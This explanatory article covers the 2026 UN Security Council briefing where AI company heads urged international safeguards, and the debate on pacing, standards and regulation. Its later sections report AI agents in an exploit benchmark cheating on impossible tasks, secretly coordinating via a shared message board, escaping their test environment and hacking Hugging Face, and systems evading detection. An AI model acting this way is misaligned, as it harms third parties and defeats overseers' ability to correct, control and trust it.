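# The appeal by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for international rules on AI at the United Nations

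## The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

On 23 September 2026, the heads of two competing American AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, spoke to the United Nations Security Council about the dangers of AI. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes Claude. Amodei told the Council that AI, if people manage it poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes both men. Both wanted governments to agree on safeguards and said that a few companies should not settle the matter alone.

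France convened the meeting under the title "Artificial Intelligence and International Security", and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. Four people briefed the Council. According to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026), a French official said the day before that they would speak in this order: the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI; Altman; Amodei; and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish and share AI models. Bengio and Altman attended in person in New York, while Amodei and Delangue joined by video, Delangue over a bad connection. Several foreign ministers attended, and the United States sent Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser.

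Reports disagree about whether Bengio is co-chair or vice-chair of the panel. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, calls him co-chair in both *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) and a Chinese-language report by 尚 and 谭 (2026), *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. The Brussels Times calls him vice-chair. Co-chair is better attested because Xinhua had people at the meeting, whereas the Brussels Times relayed what an unnamed official said the day before, possibly in translation.

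France had scheduled the meeting for the General Assembly's high-level week, when ministers are already in New York, and Altman's participation was publicly known the week before. The term "emergency session", which also appears in some accounts, therefore does not fit.

### The Council and its earlier meetings on AI

The Security Council is the UN's body for peace and security. Five of its fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and each can veto substantive decisions. The presidency changes every month. It gives a country little power over outcomes, but the president draws up the month's programme, and governments commonly use their turn to hold a prominent meeting on a subject they care about. France held the presidency in September 2026.

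The Security Council mostly deals with wars, peacekeepers and sanctions, so France had to argue that AI belonged there. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, gives the French reasoning that AI puts dual-use expertise, which can serve peaceful or harmful ends, within reach of more people in the cyber, biological and chemical domains. This argument covers misuse, in which people deliberately use AI for attacks, but it applies less clearly to loss of control, the fear that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. To bring loss of control before the Council, a country has to argue that a private company's accident can threaten international peace.

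The meeting was about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier in one year is ordinary a year or two later. Much of the concern was about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, a person still decides whether to act on it, whereas an agent can act on its own errors without that check.

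The meeting was formally a ministerial-level briefing, in which the Council invites people with relevant knowledge to inform it and its members then make statements. In an open debate, other UN member states may also ask to speak. Neither format has to end in a decision, which would require the members to vote on a resolution or agree on the text of a statement. The account by 尚 and 谭 covers the four briefers and the ministers and ambassadors who answered them, including the American and Russian speakers, who resisted global rules. It mentions no vote or adopted text.

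The Council had already held three formal meetings on AI. The United Kingdom called the first in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to the *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) from Security Council Report, which follows the Council's work. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reported that at the first, chaired by the British foreign secretary James Cleverly, China said AI should not become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. The second focused on cooperation and inclusion, and Digital Watch's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* summarises it as a discussion of how AI could benefit all nations and how to bridge the digital divides between them. Albania and the United Arab Emirates also hosted an informal meeting in December 2023 on subjects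 that included AI and hate speech.

South Korea organised the third meeting, an open debate on 24 September 2025, almost exactly a year before the French one. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired it. The United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council* lists generative AI models, decision-support systems and weapon platforms that use AI in the debate's stated purpose. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, put weapons first, telling ambassadors that humankind cannot let "killer robots" take control of warfare, according to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2025). Council members also spoke about digital inequality. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reported that they already disagreed over whether to govern AI centrally or leave it to national frameworks.

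The Center on International Cooperation calls the 2026 meeting the Council's first to focus specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems, including the potential loss of human control. Speakers had raised risks at every earlier meeting, but from 2023 to 2025 the Council mainly discussed how armies, governments and propagandists might use AI. In 2026 it also discussed what AI systems might do on their own.

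Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed Guterres and two academics, one of them Bengio, as the expected briefers for the 2025 debate. A year later, three of the four briefers ran AI companies, so governments were hearing about the dangers of frontier AI mostly from the people who build it.

### From the Hugging Face attack to the Council

In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which helps to explain why Delangue was one of the briefers.

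The attack had worried specialists for weeks, but the wider public took little notice until 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and gave the reasons on X. Coxon had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage in making a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote, adding that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but that executives use milder words with the press. The first post had 172 million views when Mok (2026) reproduced it in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. The posts Mok reproduced are Coxon's account of what colleagues fear and contain no new technical findings. They carried weight because Coxon had worked at both companies.

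Four days later, on Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, thought the essay was not necessarily a direct response to the resignation, but expected it to serve as one, given that week's public and congressional outrage.

Altman posted the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access. The head of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay, as did Elon Musk, whose company sells Anthropic much of its data centre capacity. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had spoken against slowing down.

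It was less clear how much the companies had agreed to. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace interview, Leicht and Singer (2026) list what was missing three days after the essay. The companies had no shared measure of a slower pace. A slower pace could mean limits on what models can do, on computing power, or on how a company divides its resources between running current models and developing new ones. The companies also had no agreed way to check on each other. They needed a government willing to clear legal obstacles and bind any company that broke ranks, but President Trump had indicated that he was not interested.

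ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) pointed out that both companies released new models in the week or so between these statements and the Council meeting. This is consistent with the essay, which rules out neither training nor releases, but it shows how little an outsider could infer from the word "pace" when nobody had attached a number to it.

In the General Assembly's debate, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Guterres had just named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality. As the Assembly opened, the UN's scientific panel published a description of the July attack. On 23 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation, the Australian prime minister revealed another case, in which one of OpenAI's agents had got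 into a government database of health statistics. China's president, Xi Jinping, was due to meet Trump in Washington that week.

### Amodei's essay of 12 September

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) sets out the reasoning he brought to the Council eleven days later. He had long held that an AI company could build carefully and still succeed commercially, and that its example would push competitors to be careful too. In the essay he concludes that this is no longer enough, and that companies must also slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He calls this pacing, and writes that progress "will still seem fast." He links the term to a statement that nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies had signed by mid-September.

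Amodei changed his mind for two reasons. The first was the speed of AI progress. He writes that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, each generation of models helps make a better one, which can then help more. Amodei argues that, if unchecked, the process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the resulting models. He wants companies to pursue it very carefully, "if at all".

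The other was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei grants that nobody was hurt and that the damage was small. His concern is a later, more capable swarm that is just as misaligned, meaning just as prone to pursue ends its developers did not intend. He fears that in six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei words this as a worry and offers no calculation in the passage for the timing or the damage, though news reports and commentators quickly treated it as a forecast. The scenario also assumes that alignment does not improve as capability grows, though developers do correct faults they find. As evidence against relying on such corrections, he says that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

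He also addresses an old objection to slowing down, that nobody would know what to do with the time. He thought the objection was sound in 2023, when an open letter asked for a pause. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so researchers had little dangerous behaviour to study. The models of 2026 show plenty of it. He thinks that if researchers had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment, this could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. The extra time would also let the public deliberate about how to use the technology.

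The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. In the first, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as its employees. Amodei names METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, as a candidate. The evaluators would examine the company's finished models and how it trains them, check that it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. The other two steps depend on it, because without inside access outsiders could not check whether a company had kept a promise to go slower.

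The second step is for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, writes that Amodei prefers a series of checkpoints tied to what a model can do. A model able to defeat common sandboxing, which confines software to an isolated environment, would need certified alignment properties before its release. Amodei considers limits on training compute easier to game. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law, so he asks for a waiver.

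The third step, global coordination, is the one that bears on the UN. Parekh reports four possible agreements with China, together with Amodei's estimate of each:

- a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which he thinks feasible;
- testing of models before release through a global standards body, which would be hard to give teeth;
- a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, which he puts at the edge of the possible;
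- a full pause, which he thinks unlikely any time soon.

Alongside the offer to China, Amodei wants the United States to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from it, and to crack down on smuggling and on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes him as expecting these measures to widen the American lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years". In his plan, American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because beyond that point Chinese projects that have not slowed would overtake them, run the same alignment risks, and put China in a position to dominate democracies militarily.

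Critics objected to this part of the plan. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that it was contradictory to ask for a country's cooperation while trying to hold that country back. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) objected that Amodei implies, without evidence, that people in China do not care about alignment. Shultz's objection is the more serious one for the plan, because the limit on an American slowdown exists only if Chinese developers continue at full speed. In the Carnegie interview, Singer thought they might slow down. Beijing had just dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering", but Singer expected that its position could shift once Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

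How much the appeal to the UN matters also depends on how long it would take to make AI safe. If a year or two is enough, the American lead might be long enough, and an agreement with China would be welcome but not essential. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is nowhere near that long, so on his view international coordination is probably unavoidable. He was responding to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, which he said mentioned international coordination only sparingly. Neither man can yet show how many years are needed.

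At the Council, Amodei kept close to the more feasible proposals on his own list. According to the Associated Press summary, he asked for an agreement not to let AI build biological weapons, a way to verify what models can do, and common testing standards.

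## What Altman and Amodei asked for, and how far it is regulation

### The requests in each speech

Amodei asked governments to cooperate in three areas, which Xinhua describes in more detail than other reports of the meeting. First, he wanted narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Second, he wanted evaluation and verification systems so that states can assess what frontier models can do and check whether other states keep their commitments. Third, he wanted common global standards for testing models for loss of control and misuse, and a system for notifying governments of AI incidents that matter for global security.

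Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* that Amodei wanted the Council to start with the narrow agreements. A ban on AI-made biological weapons is a sensible place to start, since governments that agree on little else still want to keep such weapons away from terrorists. The rest of the list supports agreements of this kind. Without an agreed test, a government cannot check a rival's promise about what a model can do, and so has little reason to trust it. Amodei also told the Council that the dangers were serious enough to belong on its own agenda and should not be left to economic and technology ministries alone.

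Amodei also promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" so that everything it releases is safe. He then said that, whatever Anthropic did, managing the risks was bigger than any one company. Anthropic already tests each of its models for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and publishes reports on the risks. Much of what he wanted from governments was a version of this testing and reporting that covers every developer and that outsiders can check.

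Altman's requests were more technical. He called for common international standards for frontier AI, including ways to measure capabilities and assess risks. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* that the standards would also cover human oversight and were meant to let countries compare evidence and verify compliance. Altman also wanted accurate and rapid systems for reporting and classifying AI incidents, and secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to warn each other of new vulnerabilities and threats.

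He asked that the standards not lock in incumbents, as they would if only the largest existing companies could afford to comply. He also asked that they work for both open developers, who publish their models' trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter them, and closed developers, who keep the parameters to themselves.

Altman framed all this with three principles: people must remain at the centre of decisions about AI, gains from science and a growing economy should be "by people and for people", and AI should empower individuals to realise their potential. A government could endorse all three without changing anything it does. They also sound much like the goals OpenAI had listed for itself two days earlier in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. Those goals included keeping people in the loop as AI systems improve themselves and delivering scientific progress and economic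 growth.

The most demanding idea in either speech was a condition Altman placed on companies, including his own. In Xinhua's account, companies should not build systems unless they can provide strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. In Stanciuc's account, a company should not train a model unless it can make a strong case that the model will stay under human control. Altman said no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%.

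Companies usually train a model, test it and then decide whether to release it. Altman's condition would require the argument for safety before the model exists, so the evidence would have to come from earlier or smaller models and from the company's safeguards. That argument is hard to make because larger models sometimes have abilities that their predecessors lacked. Nobody can show that a risk is zero, so somebody would have to decide how strong the argument must be, and reports of the speech give no threshold and name no judge. The condition is a promise if the company judges its own case, but companies would need a licence to train if the judge is a public authority that can refuse.

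### Standards, bans, regulation and licensing

Commentators often use "regulation" for anything a government might do about AI. The requests are easier to assess with six narrower terms:

- A standard is an agreed way of measuring or doing something, and it binds no one until a law or contract requires it. ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, is one.
- A treaty ban is a promise among states not to do a particular thing. In the Biological Weapons Convention, states promise not to develop or stockpile such weapons.
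- Regulation consists of binding rules that a public authority makes and enforces, such as the European Union's AI Act.
- Licensing is a strict form of regulation in which a company needs permission before it acts. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it.
- A power to pause lets an authority stop something that is already under way, as aviation authorities did when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.
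- Global governance is any lasting arrangement by which countries steer a matter together, from regular talks to a treaty body. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, is an example at the stronger end.

Standards and regulation often work together, as they do in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company wrote it to meet specific obligations under California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act, which require it to manage serious risks, and drew on ISO 42001 and other standards to decide how to reduce those risks. Companies also write standards before any law requires them. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes an effort called Appia that aims to make safety practices compatible across organisations, countries and supply chains.

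The table below sorts the requests to the Council in this way. Its last column gives the further step that would make each one an obligation.

| Request | Speaker | Kind | What would make it binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | Amodei | Treaty ban | States join it and apply it in national law |
| Systems to evaluate models and verify commitments | Amodei | Global governance | An agreement obliges states to let others check |
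| Common standards for testing capabilities and risks | Both | Standard | National laws or contracts require the tests |
| Notification of incidents that matter for global security | Amodei | Global governance | An agreement obliges states to notify |
| Fast reporting and classification of incidents | Altman | Standard | National laws oblige companies to report |
| Secure channels for sharing threats | Altman | Global governance | An agreement obliges members to share |
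| No building without strong evidence of safety | Altman | Rule of conduct for companies | An authority judges the evidence and can refuse |
| Three principles | Altman | Statement of aims | Too general to enforce |

Two entries are debatable. Amodei spoke of "agreements", which need not be treaties. A joint political declaration against AI-made biological weapons would fit his wording but would not be legally binding. The table lists his request among the treaty bans because he also asked for ways to verify commitments, which would be odd if he wanted only a declaration.

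Altman's standards are the other uncertain case, because he wanted countries to be able to "verify compliance" with them. Companies can comply with voluntary standards, and they routinely pay auditors to certify that they do. But when governments check compliance, it is usually because they expect companies to comply. His wording fits both a voluntary scheme that countries watch closely and a set of national laws built on the same tests.

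### Whether they asked the UN to regulate AI

Some news reports described the speeches in much stronger terms. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026), an Associated Press report, said the executives had pleaded with the UN to save the world's people by "somehow regulating" the technology. *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks* (Swartz, 2026) said they had warned that the risks now demand "global government intervention rather than corporate self-regulation."

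The detailed accounts of the speeches do not support the summary if "regulating" means that the UN should write rules for AI companies and enforce them. They report no request for a UN regulator, for a Council resolution that would bind companies, or for an authority that could license models. Borenstein and Peltz's own list of what Amodei wanted from governments includes none of these. Their statement that both men wanted countries to set "safeguards of some kind" is better supported.

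Whether they asked for binding law is harder to judge. A treaty ban on using AI for biological weapons would bind the states that joined it, and those states would then have to bind people and companies under their control. Amodei therefore asked for something that could become law, but only for one use of AI that hardly anyone defends, and the ban would leave almost all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's business untouched. Altman told the Council that the most important decisions about AI must come from democratic processes and from governments accountable to their people, and could not be left to laboratories in San Francisco alone. He was arguing for public authority over AI, which suggests a role for national governments, since no electorate chooses the Security Council.

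Neither man asked for a mandatory slowdown, although news reports before the meeting had raised that expectation. The day before, ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) described both as having called for slower development, and Reuters' *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026) reported that industry leaders wanted a coordinated slowdown. At the Council, Amodei repeated his call of 12 September to pace frontier AI development. Each man promised that his own company would slow down when safety required it, which leaves each company to decide when that is. Altman said OpenAI had slowed down before without waiting for others. Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026) summarises the speeches more accurately, as calls for restraint in AI development and international safety standards.

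Slowing down is also weaker than pausing. OpenAI made the distinction in a post about pacing its own models: "This is not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products." A company that paces its work may delay one training run while it keeps selling its existing models and continues most of its research. A government with the power to order a pause could stop any of these activities.

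It was still natural for reporters to use the word "regulate", because both companies want binding national rules. Two weeks before the meeting, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) set out OpenAI's position. Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, asked the US Congress for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on what a model can do. They would include common testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules on reporting incidents, and would apply only to the handful of well-resourced laboratories that build the most capable systems. For the rest of the world, Lehane promised to advocate "compatible international approaches" to measuring capabilities, managing risk, preserving human control and deciding when development should slow or stop.

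OpenAI was therefore asking for regulation in Washington and for standards abroad. Lehane linked the two, arguing that the United States must establish credible standards at home if it is to lead internationally. Under this plan, an international standard would become binding in a country only when its legislature wrote it into law. A country that declined to legislate would have no obligation, and neither would the companies based there, except where they did business under another country's law.

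OpenAI did not ask for licensing even in the US. Its June 2026 blueprint for federal law would require the most capable models to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. But the centre's role would be to evaluate models and recommend fixes, "not to approve or block deployments", as quoted in *OpenAI Offers a New Policy Blueprint*. That commentary notes that it is unclear what should happen if a test suggests that a model is too dangerous to deploy. OpenAI also wanted the federal law to override state laws on the same frontier risks, but in September Lehane backed several state bills as a stopgap until Congress acts.

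The blueprint is hard to reconcile with what Altman told the Council. He said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that it is safe, but the law OpenAI had proposed in June would not let the government stop a company that lacked such evidence. OpenAI might answer that it would stop voluntarily, and Lehane did promise that it would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. But other developers might not, and they are the main reason an industry-wide rule is needed.

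### Where Altman and Amodei differ

Both lists include common tests, incident reports and some means of checking compliance, but they differ on when a company has to hold back. Amodei's promise to the Council concerned the technology that Anthropic releases, whereas Altman's condition applies before a company builds a system. The stage matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were still being tested inside OpenAI, so a rule about release would not have covered them. Altman stated the stricter rule at the Council, although Amodei's September essay also addresses the period before release by proposing that outside evaluators be able to examine how a company trains its models.

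Amodei asked more of states than Altman did. He wanted them to give something up, even if only one kind of weapon, and to let others check that they had. Altman asked governments to measure, report and warn, which would not require them to give anything up. Altman's requests may therefore be easier to carry out among countries that distrust one another, provided they share information about weaknesses in their own systems. Amodei's requests would restrain states more if they accepted them.

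Altman also devoted more of his speech to the distribution of power than Amodei did. He told the Council that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose a worldview on everyone else. His insistence that standards must not lock in incumbents reflects the same concern. Reports of Amodei's requests contain no similar condition about competition or open models, although Borenstein and Peltz write that both men warned against concentrating AI's power in one company or country.

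The differences became clearer within two weeks. In an interview with Politico, Altman said the world should accept some harm from AI because the benefits are so large. In *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*, Revell (2026) lists misuse, scams and hacks among these risks and presents the remarks as a rejection of Anthropic's call for slower development. But in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports Altman saying that "catastrophic risks" should not be accepted, which matches what he had told the Council.

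*Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman also said a gap with Anthropic over regulation remained. Part of that gap lies in how each man treats ordinary misuse. If scams and minor hacks are acceptable, rules need only deal with disasters, and a government can leave most products alone. But a model that helps a criminal break into one company may also help a better-organised group break into a power grid, so a regulator who tolerates the smaller harm needs a reliable way to tell when the larger one has become possible. The common tests that both men requested would have to detect this.

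### Earlier appeals for an international body

Altman had asked for much stronger institutions three years earlier. In May 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to revoke the licence. Later that month he and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for AI projects above a certain level of capability. This authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they deployed their models. They also suggested that developers might collectively limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year. In the terms used above, they proposed global governance with regulatory powers, and the limit on growth was an early form of pacing.

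Anthropic made a smaller request to the Security Council that summer. Jack Clark, one of its founders, spoke at the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023 and published his remarks as *AI Safety and Corporate Power* (Clark, 2023). He said the two central issues were the technology's safety problems and the political power that comes with developing it. An Associated Press report, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can’t be trusted* (Lederer, 2023), quotes him as saying that the most useful step was to develop ways to test AI systems for capabilities, misuses and safety flaws. Three years later, Amodei also asked the Council for common tests, but he wanted states to use them to verify each other's commitments, and he added requests for a ban and a notification system.

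By July 2024 Altman had moved from proposing a worldwide inspectorate to proposing an alliance. In a newspaper article reported by Fortune (2024), he argued for a US-led coalition to ensure that a democratic vision of AI prevailed over an authoritarian one. A coalition of democracies does not need rival countries to admit inspectors, as a body like the IAEA does, but it has no say over what those countries build.

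Altman repeated the nuclear comparison in February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where he again proposed a body similar to the IAEA, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). He also said that the world "urgently" needs to regulate AI, according to QOSHE's *OpenAI’s Altman* (2026), a repost of an Agence France-Presse report. Altman himself was therefore using the word "regulate" seven months before the Council meeting, and reporters later applied it to his speech there.

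In June, OpenAI published a plan called *Built to benefit everyone*, which TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* describes as the start of a third phase for the company. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out its goals. The plan included an international body that could coordinate a slowdown. No single company can do this, because a developer that slows down alone may lose ground to the others.

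Amodei concentrated on national law that month. He began his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. According to ANI's *AI risks are here, time for tough rules* (2026), he wanted governments to adopt stronger regulation than transparency measures. Stronger rules would require a company's safeguards to work, whereas a transparency rule only requires the company to publish an accurate description of them, even if they are poor.

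The G7 summit of large democracies, which France hosted at Évian the same month, included a call for a US-led coalition on AI. Amodei reportedly wanted it to exclude China. On 1 July, Altman proposed a similar US-led forum in the Financial Times. Government representatives, independent technical experts and others would use it to set standards and provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the forum would also make the technology available to participating countries and companies that followed the rules. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made his own proposal that summer.

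Altman's forum would have had some leverage even without a treaty, because a member that broke the rules could lose access to the best models. This would work only while the members controlled models that others wanted and could not get elsewhere. It would have little effect on a country with strong models of its own, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, already come from China. The forum would also have given the United States and its companies considerable power over everyone else's access, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's argument that no single country should dominate AI.

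OpenAI made a new proposal on 21 September, two days before the Council met. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, described it as a coalition, while Reuters described it as an effort to develop technical standards. In its own headings, OpenAI refers to a "mechanism" to facilitate "complementary national and international frontier standards", and to common measurements and incident-reporting protocols. It also states in a heading that the United States should lead. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, noted that the standards would cover self-improving AI as well as frontier models in general. Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*, discussed the proposal in the context of talks between the United States and China.

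Over these three years, Altman dropped most of the powers he had wanted an international institution to have. The authority he proposed in 2023 would have inspected systems and restricted their use. The forum proposed in July 2026 would have set standards and rewarded those who followed them, and the mechanism proposed in September would help countries make their standards compatible. The idea of coordinating a slowdown also faded. In June it was a task for an international body, and on 9 September Lehane still listed it among the subjects for compatible international approaches. On this subject, reports of Altman's speech on 23 September mention only OpenAI's promise about its own conduct. Incident reporting, however, had become one of his main requests. The July attack is the likely reason, since by September Lehane was arguing that developers should have to notify the victims of such intrusions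 promptly.

The retreat from strong institutions can be read as realism. President Trump had rejected global regulation of AI in his speech to the UN the day before, and a proposal for an inspectorate would have had no chance of American support. An inspectorate would also need common measurements before it could start work, so asking for them first does not rule out asking for more later. A less generous reading is that the company's requests became less burdensome for it as its models became more dangerous. The record fits both readings, though Altman's return to the IAEA comparison as late as February suggests that he had not given up the larger idea on principle.

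Amodei's requests changed mainly in which countries they included. In June he reportedly wanted China outside the coalition. In September he asked for agreements that all countries can support, and he made that request to a body in which China has a veto. He still saw China as a rival, as the chip restrictions in his essay of 12 September make clear, but he sought its cooperation on a few dangers that threaten both China and the United States.

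OpenAI has since returned to the idea of shared limits. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in the autumn, describes pacing as a combination of collective action among laboratories, government measures that change incentives, and international collaboration. OpenAI then proposed that developers agree on successive capability thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post. This brings the condition that Altman put to the Council closer to a procedure, but the proposal leaves open where each threshold lies and how a developer would pass the check.

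## The dangers they named: misuse, loss of control and concentrated power

Yoshua Bengio, who spoke first, was the only briefer to name all three dangers. Xinhua reports that he listed catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control over AI systems. Altman spoke next and largely agreed, but according to Stanciuc he named two main dangers, that people lose control of the future and that a small group ends up holding the power AI brings. Amodei also named two, misuse, with biological weapons as his example, and loss of control. Loss of control was the only danger on all three lists. It is also the danger for which the most new evidence emerged in 2026, and people disagree most about what that evidence means.

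Bengio told the Council that systems from leading companies had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) quotes him on a danger that "none can contain alone and that does not respect the borders we defend." *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also said the companies themselves admit the risks could be catastrophic, and that he called for licensing of frontier AI. Neither Altman nor Amodei went as far as licensing. Bengio had described the same three dangers to the Council a year earlier, according to the UN summary of the September 2025 debate, but by 2026 he could also point to a real attack.

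### Telling the dangers apart

Misuse means that people deliberately use AI for attacks, and loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI. Concentrated power means that very few companies, people or countries control powerful AI.

The three dangers can be distinguished by who wanted the harm. In misuse, an attacker wanted it and the AI system did as the attacker intended. In loss of control, the system causes harm that nobody in charge wanted and nobody can stop. Concentrated power does harm without any attack, because the AI may work exactly as its owners wish while everyone else loses their say.

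Suppose a user asks an agent to compile some sales figures, and the agent breaks into a system behind a login page to get them. This is misalignment, because the agent pursued the task by means its user would have forbidden. It would be misuse if the user had known the agent would break in and told it to go ahead. The user and the developer still have control if either can see what happened, stop the agent and correct it. They have lost control if the agent successfully hides the break-in or keeps running after someone tries to shut it down.

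Misalignment can therefore cause loss of control, but not by itself. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, quotes Bengio on three conditions: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel's definition of loss of control also covers a system that people can sometimes stop, but not "reliably". This is broader than the definition above, because it includes cases where a company stops its agents only by luck.

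These dangers can overlap. If criminals release a self-spreading agent that they cannot recall, misuse leads to loss of control. If a government alone has access to the best models and uses them to break into its opponents' computers, concentrated power has made the misuse easier. If an army's AI chooses targets as its commanders intend, the case does not fit neatly into any of the three categories.

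### The attack on Hugging Face

The fullest outside account of the July attack is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

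OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can turn a specified software weakness into a working attack. An agent proves its success by retrieving a hidden piece of data, called a flag. On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents running on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that the company calls highly persistent. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible because of an oversight by the test's developers.

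Agents with impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat. They all installed software from the same internal store, where some noticed traces of other agents. One found a way to leave messages there, and another wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." More than 50 agents were taking part within a few hours, and about 1,200 by 13 July.

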